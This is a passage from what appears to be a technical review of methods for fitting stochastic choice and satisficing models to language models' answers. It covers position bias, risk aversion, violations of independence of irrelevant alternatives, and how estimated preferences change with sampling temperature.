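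Newer models also do well on pairwise tests. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one utility ranking to the pairwise choices of each of seven models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four subject areas. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices overall and at least 88.9 percent in each area. The models also passed the transitivity checks.

A model can correctly predict which option wins more often and still be wrong about how often it wins. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, A must beat C at least 70 percent of the time. Any model with one fixed score per option and independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this condition. The seven language models they tested violated it in nearly every task by more than sampling error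 could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but also the old woman rather than the athlete.

Random utility can accommodate such cycles, so passing its test is a modest achievement. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) give the example of a politician who speaks as a committed republican half the time and as a socialist the other half, on the same issues. A random utility model with two rankings fits this politician perfectly, but few people would call the behaviour rational. In data from 26 people, Ok and Tserenjigmid found four whose choices fitted random utility but violated even weak stochastic transitivity.

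### What a failure means for a fitted utility

Because adding an option can change the scores of the others, a fitted utility may hold only for menus like those tested. If IIA fails but random utility holds, a single distribution of rankings still accounts for choices from every menu, and a researcher who estimates it can predict choices from untested menus. If random utility also fails, no such distribution exists, and a utility fitted to pairs may describe pairs well but be badly wrong about menus of three.

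For Gemma 4 31B the possible error is large. If the fitted utilities put the odds between two portfolios at 3 to 1, and adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed those odds by a factor of 15, they would become 45 to 1 or 1 to 5. The quadratic formula explained 98 percent of the variation in this model's scores on pairs, so a good fit on pairs does not rule out such an error.

The same caution applies to the estimates of risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β from about 0.003 to 0.011. In the earlier comparison between a portfolio returning 5 percent and one with twice its standard deviation, Qwen 3 8B would be indifferent if the riskier portfolio returned about 6 percent, and Ministral 3 8B would be indifferent at about 9 percent.

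But when Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact table, the estimate fell from 0.011 to 0.004 for Ministral 3 8B, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which is practically indifference to risk. The standard errors for the original wording were at most 0.0004, so they greatly understate the uncertainty about how these models treat risk in general. The larger models' estimates varied less, and Gemma 4 31B's stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 under all three wordings.

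The position of the portfolios matters most when they are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position after the two portfolios had swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of the pairs that required a trade-off, and in 42 percent of those where the fitted utilities were equal. Fitted utilities are therefore least dependable when the choice is close, which is when the user would most need to know the model's preference.

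Training can reduce the violations. Buchanan and Foster trained with several consistency penalties, including one for changing the odds when a worse option is added, and the IIA index of one trained version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.36 to 0.95. Asking about each option separately can also help. When the AltSlate researchers asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels changed the ratio of the answers by at most 2 percent. However, picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list.

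## Can a random satisficing model be fitted to sampled answers?

The loosest form of a random satisficing model fits any table of choice frequencies, so a good fit alone is uninformative. To learn more, the researcher has to record the order of the options in every prompt, vary how good the options are, and allow for stray answers. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to a language model's answers, although a recent study of logic puzzles comes close.

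### A fixed threshold and a random search

Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean's *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (2015, published in the Journal of Economic Theory in 2016) turned Simon's idea into a model that can be tested on choice frequencies. The chooser has a fixed utility for every option, with no ties, and a fixed threshold, so only the search order is random. The chooser takes the first option that reaches the threshold or, if none does, searches the whole menu and takes the best one. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller wants a funny, well-reviewed book that is long enough for a flight and not by Dan Brown. The traveller buys the first book that meets these criteria and, if none does, goes back for the best one available.

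If apartments A and B are good enough and C isn't, the chooser never takes C, and A's share of the choices is the probability that A comes before B in the search. Choices are random only when at least two options on the menu are good enough.

If the search order can follow a different distribution on every menu, the model fits any data. An analyst can simply assume that every apartment is good enough and that A, B and C come up first 62, 30 and 8 percent of the time. Aguiar and colleagues therefore assume that every option on a menu has some chance of coming first. If the data cover every menu, the good-enough options are then exactly those that the chooser sometimes picks from every menu that contains them. The frequencies fit this version of the model if and only if they meet two conditions:

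1. If the chooser never picks an option from some menu that contains it, then on every other menu it picks that option either always or never.
2. The choices reveal a consistent ranking. If a chain of choices shows A to be at least as good as C, the chooser can't take C from a menu on which it never takes A.

For example, a chooser might always take A when A is available but split evenly between B and C when it isn't. This violates the first condition. The even split means B is good enough, so B should sometimes come up before A and be chosen.

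These conditions still allow violations of regularity, because adding an option may change which apartment the chooser usually sees first. Aguiar and colleagues rule this out by assuming a single distribution of search orders over all options, with the chooser skipping whatever isn't on the menu. For instance, a book with a bright pink cover may catch the eye early whatever else is on the shelf. They prove that complete data fit this stricter model if and only if the data satisfy the two conditions and all the Block–Marschak inequalities.

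The stricter model is a special case of random utility. Each search order defines a ranking, with the good-enough options first, in the order of search, followed by the rest from best to worst. The chooser always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu, and the distribution of rankings is the same for every menu.

### The flat-frequency test

Suppose four apartments have values of 10, 7, 6 and 2, the threshold is 5, and every search order is equally likely. The first three apartments each get one third of the choices and the last gets none. If the second apartment's value rises from 7 to 9, these shares stay the same, because it was already above the threshold.

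Under a Luce rule with weights exp(value/2), the same renovation raises the second apartment's share from 16 to 34 percent. The table shows its share at other values, with the other three apartments unchanged:

| Value of the second apartment | Satisficing | Luce rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 33% | 10% |
| 7 | 33% | 16% |
| 9 | 33% | 34% |
| 11 | 33% | 59% |

Satisficing predicts that choice frequencies jump at the threshold, whereas the Luce rule predicts a steady rise. The researcher needs to find both the flat part and the jump, because frequencies would also be flat if the model's choices didn't depend on the renovated feature.

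The value of finding no change depends on how small a change the data could have revealed. With 400 draws of each version, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two shares near one third is about 6.5 percentage points. Narrowing it to 3 points takes about 1,900 draws of each.

The researcher should also raise the option's value past that of its best rival. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019) study a chooser with a fixed ranking who notices only some options each time and takes the best of them. If such a chooser notices each apartment half the time, and we ignore the occasions when none is noticed, the shares from best to worst are about 53, 27, 13 and 7 percent. Raising the second apartment's value from 7 to 9 doesn't change these shares either, because it still ranks second. Raising it to 11 makes that apartment the best and increases its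 share from 27 to 53 percent, whereas a satisficer's choices would stay the same.

### Why the model needs a tremble

The exact theory doesn't suit softmax. A satisficer never takes the apartment worth 2 when a good one is available, but untruncated softmax gives every option some probability. Taken literally, this means every option counts as good enough, so the two conditions hold automatically. With a single distribution of search orders, the only remaining test is whether the data fit random utility. Aguiar and colleagues point this out for any data in which every option has a positive share.

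A single stray answer has the same effect in a finite sample. If the model picks the worst apartment 3 times in 1,000 and a good one otherwise, the worst apartment must be above the threshold under the exact theory. Top-p truncation can cause the opposite problem by removing a satisfactory apartment that the model rarely picks, which makes it look unsatisfactory.

The usual remedy is a tremble, a small probability ε that the chooser ignores its rule and picks at random. For option i on menu M,

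P(i | M) = (1 − ε) · S(i | M) + ε/|M|,

where |M| is the number of options and S(i | M) is the satisficing probability. If at least one option is good enough, a simple choice for S is

S(i | M) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ for good-enough options, and 0 for the others.

The sum runs over the good-enough options on the menu, and the weight w measures how readily an option comes up in the search. If no option is good enough, S is 1 for the best one and 0 for the rest. The researcher then looks for the threshold, weights and tremble that maximise the log-likelihood

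Σ_M Σᵢ n(i, M) · ln P(i | M),

where n(i, M) is the number of times the model picked option i from menu M. With equal weights and a tremble of 4 percent, the four apartments get 33, 33, 33 and 1 percent.

Different parts of the data identify the three components. The tremble is estimated from choices of options that are not good enough, made when a good enough option was available. In the example, the worst apartment gets 1 percent of the choices on a menu of four, which implies a tremble of 4 percent. If every option on every menu is good enough, there are no such choices, and the tremble is hard to separate from the search weights.

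The search weights are estimated from the shares of the good-enough options. These shares follow Luce's formula, but the weights measure how easily each option comes up rather than how good it is. Sampled answers that satisfy IIA are therefore not evidence against satisficing.

The data identify the threshold only up to an interval. Any threshold above 2 and up to 6 gives the same probabilities on the four-apartment menu, so the researcher has to vary an apartment's value within that range to find where the probabilities change. The likelihood changes only when the threshold crosses an option's value, so a computer can't find the best threshold by small adjustments. It has to try a threshold in each gap between neighbouring values and estimate the other parameters each time.

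Menus with only bad options provide another test, because a satisficer chooses more consistently from them. With a tremble of 4 percent, it chooses at random between apartments worth 10 and 6, but picks an apartment worth 4 over one worth 2 98 percent of the time. The Luce rule from the example gives the better apartment an 88 percent chance in the first pair and a 73 percent chance in the second.

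A uniform tremble is a crude assumption, since a language model's errors may favour the better of the bad options. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, use a looser form from robust statistics, in which the ε part can follow any distribution. For the four apartments with ε at 4 percent, this requires only that each good apartment receive at least 32 percent of the choices. The Luce shares from the example, about 73, 16, 10 and 1 percent, would require an ε of about 71 percent to fit uniform-search satisficing.

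### A random threshold and a fixed list

In *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, Kovach and Ülkü (2020) model a chooser who draws a random threshold, goes down a list in a fixed order, and takes the first option that is at least as good as the threshold. If no option meets the threshold, the chooser picks nothing. They characterise the model with two axioms and show that it is a special case of random utility.

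In general, choice frequencies don't fully reveal the preference and the list in this model, although they do in a special version that Kovach and Ülkü describe. With a language model, the researcher writes the list into the prompt and can test directly whether the choices follow it. One prediction is that the chooser never takes an option listed after a better one, because any threshold the later option meets would have stopped the search at the better one. If the list runs 10, 7, 6, 2, the chooser takes the first apartment whenever it takes any.

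Listing the apartments from worst to best gives the most information about the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 in 60 percent of runs and 8 in the rest. On the list 2, 6, 7, 10, the chooser takes the apartment worth 6 in 60 percent of runs and the one worth 10 in 40 percent. To learn how often the threshold exceeds the value of the best apartment, the researcher also has to accept "none of these" as an answer. Chang and colleagues told their models that this was not a valid reply, which is reasonable for a test of random utility but makes it impossible to measure how often the threshold is that high.

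A random threshold also complicates the flat-frequency test. With the same two thresholds and a shuffled list, the apartment worth 7 gets 20 percent of the choices. If its value rises to 9, it also meets the higher threshold, and its share rises to 40 percent. The Luce rule predicts a similar rise, from 16 to 34 percent. Fixing the order of the list distinguishes the two models. If the apartment worth 10 always comes first, the satisficer takes it every time, before and after the renovation. The Luce rule still predicts the same rise because it does not depend on order.

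### Shuffled lists and position bias

Researchers shuffle the options to cancel position bias, but if a model goes down the list in order, shuffling also randomises its search. A chooser that always takes the first apartment worth at least 5 is deterministic, but over all 24 orders of the four apartments it picks each of the three that qualify one third of the time, just like a chooser whose search is random. Aguiar and colleagues leave open whether the chooser varies the search or a bookshop rearranges its displays without the analyst's knowledge. In an experiment with prompts, the researcher rearranges the options and can record their order.

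Position bias can produce data similar to a satisficer's. Columbia Business School reports a study by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which language models consistently favoured the first option, regardless of its label or how the researchers framed the question. A satisficer that considers options in list order also takes the first one when all the options are good. Buchanan and Foster's check with two identical portfolios can't separate the two explanations, because a satisficer would also take the first of two identical good options.

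Comparing choices under particular option orders can distinguish the three choosers in the table: a list-order satisficer with a threshold of 5, a model that always picks the first option, and the Luce rule with 2 points added to the first option's score.

| Values in the order listed | List-order satisficer | Always first | Luce rule with first-place bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 6, 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 in 95% of answers |
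| 6, 2, 7, 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 and 10 in 45% each |
| 2, 6, 7, 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 in 67%, 6 in 9% |
| 2, 10, 7, 6 | 10 | 2 | 10 in 67%, 6 in 9% |
| Shares of 10, 7, 6 and 2 over all 24 orders | 33 / 33 / 33 / 0 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 61 / 22 / 15 / 3 |

Between the second and third orders, the bad apartment moves from second place to first, which doesn't change the satisficer's choice but does change the other two columns. The fourth order keeps the bad apartment first and swaps the apartments worth 6 and 10 behind it. Compared with the third order, only the satisficer's choice changes.

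A real model may also choose an option more often in second place than in fourth, so the researcher should give every place its own bonus. If each bonus is a fixed addition to the score, moving two apartments changes the log-odds between them by the same amount however good they are. For a satisficer, the effect of a move depends on whether the apartments reach the threshold. The researcher can therefore test whether the effect of an option's place depends on its value.

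Chang and colleagues shuffled the watches for every request, so a model that took the first watch above a fixed threshold would have had the same distribution of search orders on every menu. Its pooled choices would then have fitted random utility. The same holds for a random threshold whose distribution is the same on every menu, and for a uniform tremble at a constant rate. Chang and colleagues rejected random utility for GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so neither model chose watches in any of these ways.

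The result still allows a threshold that depends on the menu. Suppose the threshold is 5, and apartments worth 10, 7 and 6 are each chosen a third of the time. Adding an apartment worth 12 then raises the threshold to 8. Only the apartments worth 12 and 10 are now good enough, so the share of the apartment worth 10 rises from 33 to 50 percent. This violates regularity, although the chooser is still satisficing.

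### Does a model that has read the whole menu search it?

A language model processes the whole prompt before it draws its first answer token, so if the answer is a single letter, the model cannot have stopped before reading about apartment D. In that case, "search order" only describes whatever determines which good-enough option the model picks, such as the option's place in the list or its wording.

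A random satisficing model can fit the sampled answers whether or not the language model searches. Aguiar and colleagues note that their model with menu-specific search orders makes the same predictions as one in which the chooser sees every option, is indifferent among the best ones, and breaks ties at random. Flat frequencies would therefore show that the language model treats all good apartments alike, but wouldn't show that it stopped looking after finding one.

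Softmax can also produce flat frequencies without any search. If a network's scores rise steeply around a value of 5 and level off on either side, all the good apartments get nearly equal shares. On a menu of only bad apartments, the shares would also be nearly equal, whereas a satisficer would pick the best one.

For choices without reasoning, Buchanan and Foster's results are evidence against satisficing. In all twelve of their models, when one portfolio had more return and less risk than the other, it got the higher probability. A satisficer that searched the options in uniformly random order would have chosen equally often between two portfolios that were both good enough. Satisficing could therefore explain the results only if the worse portfolio fell below the threshold in every pair where the other was better on both measures. But each menu had only two options, and satisficing is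 more plausible when there are many.

"Search" has a more concrete meaning when the model writes a reasoning trace. The model may discuss the apartments one by one and stop at the first acceptable one. The researcher can then replace the apartments it never mentioned with much better ones, run the new prompt many times, and see whether the choice frequencies change. This test is better evidence than the trace alone, because written reasoning is not a reliable record of the model's computation.

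Researchers who study human choice have also collected data on the search itself. *A Satisficing Choice Model* collects search data in a visual experiment and models search and evaluation jointly, because satisficing depends on the order in which people examine the options. *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* compares models of people choosing among 9, 16, 25 or 36 options. On choices and response times alone, a probabilistic form of satisficing driven by gaze generally fitted slightly better than its rivals. But a model in which people accumulate and compare evidence did best once the researchers also considered how gaze related to choice.

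### The nearest study with language models

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models logic puzzles with several valid solutions and told them that any valid solution was acceptable. In the main task, the models had to match five entities with five values. A list of facts ruled out some matches, leaving two, four or six solutions. Over 32 requests per puzzle, each model returned one particular solution far more often than it would have by choosing randomly among the valid ones.

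Hou and Tang tried to predict the favourite solution by taking the first solution an ordered search would reach. The search that worked best starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values, tries those values in the order the prompt states them, and stops at the first complete solution. On new puzzles, they compared it with a search that takes the entities in name order. Where the two searches predicted different solutions, 42 to 48 percent of answers from the three main models matched the fewest-values prediction and 11 to 16 percent matched the name-order prediction.

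Reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the values shifted 38 to 42 percentage points of the answers towards the newly predicted solution. Reversing the order in which it listed the ruled-out values shifted only 4 to 7 points. A search would produce this difference, because a solver tries values in the order they appear but has to check every restriction, wherever it appears. A general bias towards early text would not obviously produce it.

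The models could reach the other solutions. When the researchers added facts that left only one valid solution, the three main models found it in at least 95 percent of requests on average, even if they had rarely given it before. Asking the models to choose at random hardly spread their answers over more solutions, but shuffling the prompt spread them considerably. This pattern is consistent with a nearly deterministic search that looks random only when the data are pooled.

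Hou and Tang also fitted a mixture of eight search procedures and uniform choice among the valid solutions. In the five models for which they report the weights, the search procedures received 52 to 80 percent. Uniform choice received the remaining 20 to 48 percent, which is far too large to call a tremble, so search accounts for only part of the behaviour.

The models didn't always search in the order of the prompt, either. When scheduling a meeting, five of the six favoured the earliest time, and shuffling the text didn't make the answers more varied. On the main puzzles, the models went through the values in the order listed, but not the entities. A researcher who assumes that models search in list order could therefore reject satisficing when only that assumption is wrong.

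The study doesn't estimate a threshold, because the puzzle's rules determine which solutions are acceptable and all valid solutions are equally good. Hou and Tang stress that their rule describes the answers, not the computation inside the model. When they asked four of the models for a different solution, the new answer continued the predicted search more often than chance in only three of eight cases.

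### A design that would settle more

A direct test needs options whose quality ranking doesn't depend on taste, such as apartments that are identical except for rent. The lists should have 4, 16 and 36 apartments, since a model that compares every option on a short list may not do so on a long one.

The study could start with a prompt that asks for the first apartment on the list that rents for less than 1,500 dollars. The researcher then knows the threshold and the search order, and the estimation should recover both. A second version would say only that any rent below 1,500 dollars is acceptable, and a third would mention no limit. Only the third can show whether the model satisfices without being told to.

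In each version, the researcher would vary one apartment's rent in small steps, from clearly too expensive to cheaper than all the others, and keep the order of the list fixed within each comparison. Some lists would start with a bad apartment, some would run from worst to best, and some would contain only bad apartments. If an open-weight model gives single-letter answers, the researcher can use token probabilities instead of counting sampled answers.

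The researcher would then fit each candidate model to some of the menus and compare how well it predicts the rest. The candidates should include satisficing with a tremble, the Luce rule with place bonuses, and random attention, for which Cattaneo and colleagues provide software. González-Valdés and Ortúzar (2018) present another version of satisficing, a discrete choice model, in *The Stochastic Satisficing model*. Before looking at real answers, the researcher should simulate data from every candidate and check that the fitting procedure can identify which model generated the data.

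If all these models fail, a broader test can show whether the problem lies in their specific formulas. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) allows both the ranking and the set of options considered to vary. It requires that the distribution of rankings be the same on every menu and that, for each ranking, the chance of considering a particular set of options never rise when the menu grows. Either requirement alone is compatible with any data, but together they rule some data out. Satisficing with random search and random utility meets both requirements, so data that violate them would count against this form of satisficing even if the language model's preferences vary from run to run.

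## What happens to the estimates when the temperature changes?

When a model answers with a single letter, doubling the temperature should halve every coefficient a researcher estimates. The ranking of the options and the ratios between coefficients should stay the same. Published checks mostly find stable rankings and fairly stable ratios. Researchers have done less to test whether the coefficients shrink as predicted. In the most detailed study, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell as the temperature rose, though apparently not in proportion. Claude's showed no clear trend.

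### The proportional-scaling test

The prediction follows from temperature's role as a scale parameter: in Buchanan and Foster's model, the odds between options depend on temperature only through κ/T. To test it, a researcher can sample the same menus at several temperatures above zero, such as 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5, and fit three versions of the logit model to all the answers:

1. One set of coefficients for all temperatures, divided by T.
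2. One set of coefficients, multiplied by a free factor at each temperature.
3. A separate set of coefficients at each temperature.

If version 2 fits clearly better than version 1, the scale doesn't follow 1/T. If version 3 fits clearly better than version 2, the ratios between coefficients also change with temperature. That is a more serious problem, because willingness to pay and risk aversion are such ratios. With eight coefficients and four temperatures, the versions have 8, 11 and 32 free parameters.

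Even single-letter answers can fail the comparison between versions 1 and 2, because the utility formula never describes the scores perfectly. Suppose the gap between two letters' scores is κ times the difference in utility plus a misfit that varies from menu to menu with standard deviation s. The logit model treats this misfit as extra noise, and the fitted coefficient is roughly

κ / √(T² + 0.3s²).

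| Temperature | Coefficient without misfit | Coefficient with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | about 0.9κ |
| 0.5 | 2κ | about 0.8κ |
| 1 | κ | about 0.7κ |
| 2 | 0.5κ | about 0.4κ |

With this much misfit, quadrupling the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cuts the estimate only by about half. The formula also explains why researchers can get finite coefficients at temperature 0, even though repeated answers to the same prompt hardly vary.

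Pooling the two orders of a pair can even make the estimated preference rise with temperature. Suppose apartment A scores 1 point higher than B on merit, and whichever apartment is listed first gains 3 points. At temperature 0.5, the model nearly always picks the first apartment, so A's share over both orders is only 51 percent. That share rises to 55 percent at temperature 1 and 57 percent at temperature 2. An analyst who ignores position would conclude that the model's preference for A grows stronger as its answers become more random. Adding a position term to the regression prevents this error.

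If the model writes anything before it chooses, there is no reason to expect the estimated sensitivity to scale in proportion to 1/T, because temperature also affects the text before the final letter, and that text affects the letters' scores. The estimated sensitivity may fall faster than 1/T, stay flat or rise, and the ranking may reverse, as it did in the example with seven opening tokens. The sensitivity would stay flat if a higher temperature changed the wording of the reasoning but hardly ever its conclusion.

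### GPT-4o and Claude on insurance claims and urns

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely choices follow expected utility. The choice rule is softmax again, with α times an option's expected utility in place of the logit score. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each weighted by how likely the chooser thinks that consequence is. The sensitivity α is zero for a chooser who picks at random and grows without limit as the chooser approaches always taking the best option. The analyst doesn't know the chooser's beliefs or utilities, so the fitting program estimates them along with α.

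In Helzner's first task, insurance triage, the language model wrote a short assessment of each claim, then read its assessments and chose one claim to forward for investigation. *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (2026), Helzner's less technical account, describes a problem with four claims: a sports injury, water damage, hail damage to a car, and a $60,000 theft from a business with no sign of forced entry. Helzner presented the problem in three orders, and GPT-4o chose the theft claim in all three at temperature 0.

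There were 100 such problems, drawn from a pool of 30 claims. Each appeared in three orders, for 300 choices at each of five temperatures. A second task replaced the claims with Ellsberg-style urn gambles, in which some of the odds are unknown. GPT-4o's temperatures ran from 0 to 1.5, but Claude's stopped at 1, the highest value Anthropic allowed.

Helzner estimated α separately at each temperature and drew a straight line through the five estimates. The table gives the probability that this line slopes downward, according to the fitted models in *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026). A value of 50 percent would be no evidence in either direction.

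| Model and task | All five temperatures | Without temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, urns | 98% | 77% |
| Claude, insurance | 56% | – |
| Claude, urns | 77% | – |

GPT-4o's decline is clear on both tasks, but much of the evidence on the urns comes from temperature 1.5, at which Claude was not tested. Without that temperature, GPT-4o's figure for the urns is the same as Claude's. Helzner concludes that the choice of language model matters more than the task. The insurance data give this some support, with a probability of about 82 percent that GPT-4o's line is steeper than Claude's over a comparable range. On the urns that probability is only 61 percent. Helzner ran two of the four combinations of model and task only after Claude's choices on the urns had failed to reproduce GPT-4o's result on insurance, and describes the analysis as exploratory.

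In Helzner's *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), Claude's slope on insurance is −2.9, with a 90 percent interval from −43 to 31. That interval includes GPT-4o's slope of −24.6, so Claude's flat line doesn't show that temperature had no effect.

The same data are much more informative about proportional scaling. If α were proportional to 1/T, Claude's estimate at temperature 0.2 would be five times its estimate at 1. The actual estimates were 53 and 56, with 90 percent intervals of 36 to 81 and 37 to 84. Even the top of the first interval is only about twice the bottom of the second. For GPT-4o, the estimate at 0.3 would be 2.3 times the estimate at 0.7. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity: Initial Results* reports that the two differed by only about 1.5 points, with standard deviations of 15 to 19.

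The models wrote assessments at each temperature before choosing, and the fitted utilities surely contain some misfit, so this isn't a failure of softmax. Helzner's starting assumptions also favoured values of α between 5.5 and 67, which pulls very high estimates down.

In the report on Claude, Helzner gives several possible reasons why Claude responds less to temperature than GPT-4o does. Claude's choices may already be noisy at temperature 0, or its assessments may change less with temperature. Anthropic's training may also have made Claude's decisions robust, so that the wording varies while the chosen claim stays the same. And the same temperature may produce different amounts of randomness in different companies' models. Helzner says the experiments can't show which of these explanations is right. Sampling error is a simpler possible explanation, and the intervals are easily wide enough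 to allow for it.

The experiments test only half of the prediction. They give fairly good estimates of α but poor estimates of beliefs and utilities, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices. The experiments therefore can't show whether the trade-offs behind the choices stayed the same.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also old models, released in 2024. The text gives the model in the Claude insurance experiment as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the printed settings list Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a custom temperature, so the experiment can't be repeated on them.

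### Why stable average utilities are not stable choices

The best-known check of temperature comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For most experiments, they asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

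P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z.

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. The number of draws per prompt affected the estimates more than temperature did, especially for GPT-4o. That is plausible, since a share near one half has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points when it is estimated from ten draws.

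The correlation is good evidence that temperature left the broad ranking intact, but no evidence that the choice probabilities stayed the same, because these also depend on the variances. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model chooses the better one 84 percent of the time. If a higher temperature doubles both standard deviations, this falls to 69 percent, and if a lower one halves them, it rises to 98 percent. The means are identical in all three cases, so they correlate perfectly. They would also correlate perfectly if a temperature change doubled every mean.

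The ranking can also change even when the correlation is above 0.99. When a list includes both kayaks and asteroids, the correlation mostly reflects the enormous differences between outcomes. Suppose the true means have a standard deviation of 1 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimates at two temperatures will then correlate at 0.99, but two outcomes whose true means differ by 0.1 will swap places between the two sets of estimates more than a third of the time.

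Comparing the rankings directly gives similar results. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B's pairwise choices between 15 countries at temperature 1 with its choices at five lower temperatures, down to 0. The rankings at lower temperatures had an average correlation of at least 0.976 with those at temperature 1, and countries moved by about half a place or less on average. The researchers also tested whether the setting in which they asked the question changed the choices, and found significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons at temperature 1 and in 25 to 31 at the lower temperatures. More consistent choices at lower temperatures would produce this increase, because they make the same underlying difference easier to detect.

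The scale matters to anyone who uses the shares themselves. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a language model to simulate shoppers and estimate the market share of Pampers diapers. Above temperature 1, the simulated shares moved towards an even split. A forecast of market share therefore depends on the temperature, even if the model's trade-off between price and brand stays the same.

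### Do the ratios stay the same?

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, the willingness-to-pay study from February 2026, tests the ratios more directly. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two hotel rooms in each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price and six features, including the view, the floor and access to the hotel's club. The researchers ran all the pairs once at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, presenting each pair in both orders every time.

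The amounts the models would pay at temperature 0 were generally representative of those at 0.7, whether the researchers fitted the ten runs separately or together. The separate runs varied most for Llama 3.3 70B and least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At temperature 0 there is only one answer per pair, so the noise the estimates rely on has to come from misfit between pairs. This failed for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the researchers told it that the guest was a student on a tight budget. It always took the cheaper room, so they couldn't estimate its willingness to pay.

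This result supports stable ratios, but the estimates are too imprecise for a strict test. At temperature 0, Llama 3.3 70B's estimated willingness to pay for a harbour view was 511 Hong Kong dollars with the rooms in one order and 193 with the order swapped. For GPT-4o, the figures were 116 and 365. Differences this large could easily hide a moderate effect of temperature. Cutting the description of the club's services also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's estimated willingness to pay for club access from 1,874 to 864 dollars. For these models, the order and description of the rooms are a bigger concern than the choice between temperatures 0 and 0.7.

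*PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that book on a customer's behalf, used temperature 0.7 to rescore five models that had almost always picked the same position and two that had responded to the options. Four of the five kept their position habit. The extra randomness weakened the habit in the fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, but didn't reveal much of a preference, since price explained very little of its choices.

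The two responsive models kept the signs of their coefficients, as predicted. But Gemma3 4B's price coefficient grew, when more sampling noise should have shrunk it. *PriceBench* interprets this as a change in scale, not in the model's preferences. Sampling error could produce such growth, and so could position bias, as in the example with the 3-point bonus.

### What a temperature sweep can diagnose

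The most reassuring pattern is for the scale to fall as temperature rises while the ratios and rankings stay the same. This suggests that the researcher is measuring a preference through noise, and that temperature mainly determines how many draws are required. If the estimated value of a view is 30 dollars at every temperature, the estimate doesn't depend on which temperature the researcher chose. It may still depend on the wording or the order of the options, because varying the temperature can't distinguish a bias from a preference.

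Misfit, pooled orders and written reasoning can all keep the scale from following 1/T, and the ratios may still be unchanged. A change in the ratios is more serious if it exceeds sampling error. It suggests that the temperature helps to produce the trade-off, so the researcher should report the temperature with the estimate. The researcher should turn off top-p and top-k for the whole sweep, since a cut-off that removes different options at different temperatures can also change the ratios.

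If an open-weight model reasons before answering, a researcher can set separate temperatures for the reasoning and the final letter to find out which one changes the ratios. If the ratios change when only the reasoning's temperature varies, the effect comes from what the model writes in its reasoning. A similar experiment on Helzner's insurance task would save one set of assessments and vary the temperature only for the choice among the claims.

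A reversal, in which one answer overtakes another as the temperature changes, is the clearest sign that the setting matters. Temperature alone can't cause a reversal between single-token answers, so one larger than sampling error must have another cause, such as reasoning text or several tokens that spell the same answer. If a model that reasons picks apartment A most often at temperature 0.5 and B most often at 1, the researcher can't tell from either count alone which apartment it prefers.

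## Is the sampler's randomness part of the agent's own choice rule?

Experiments can't fully settle this question, because the answer depends partly on what counts as the agent. They can show whether a language model deliberately uses the sampler's randomness to make choices, and mostly it doesn't. When a researcher tells current models to pick an option with a probability of two thirds, those that reason before answering pick it almost every time. The remaining randomness could still belong to the model, just as a basketball player's misses belong to the player even though they are unintended.

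### Why people give different answers

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) sorts the explanations of random human choice into three groups. A person's tastes may change from moment to moment. A person with stable tastes may evaluate the options noisily and make mistakes. Or the person may randomise deliberately. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) studies simpler reasons: people may be indifferent between the best options, unable to compare them, or curious enough to try a worse one now and then.

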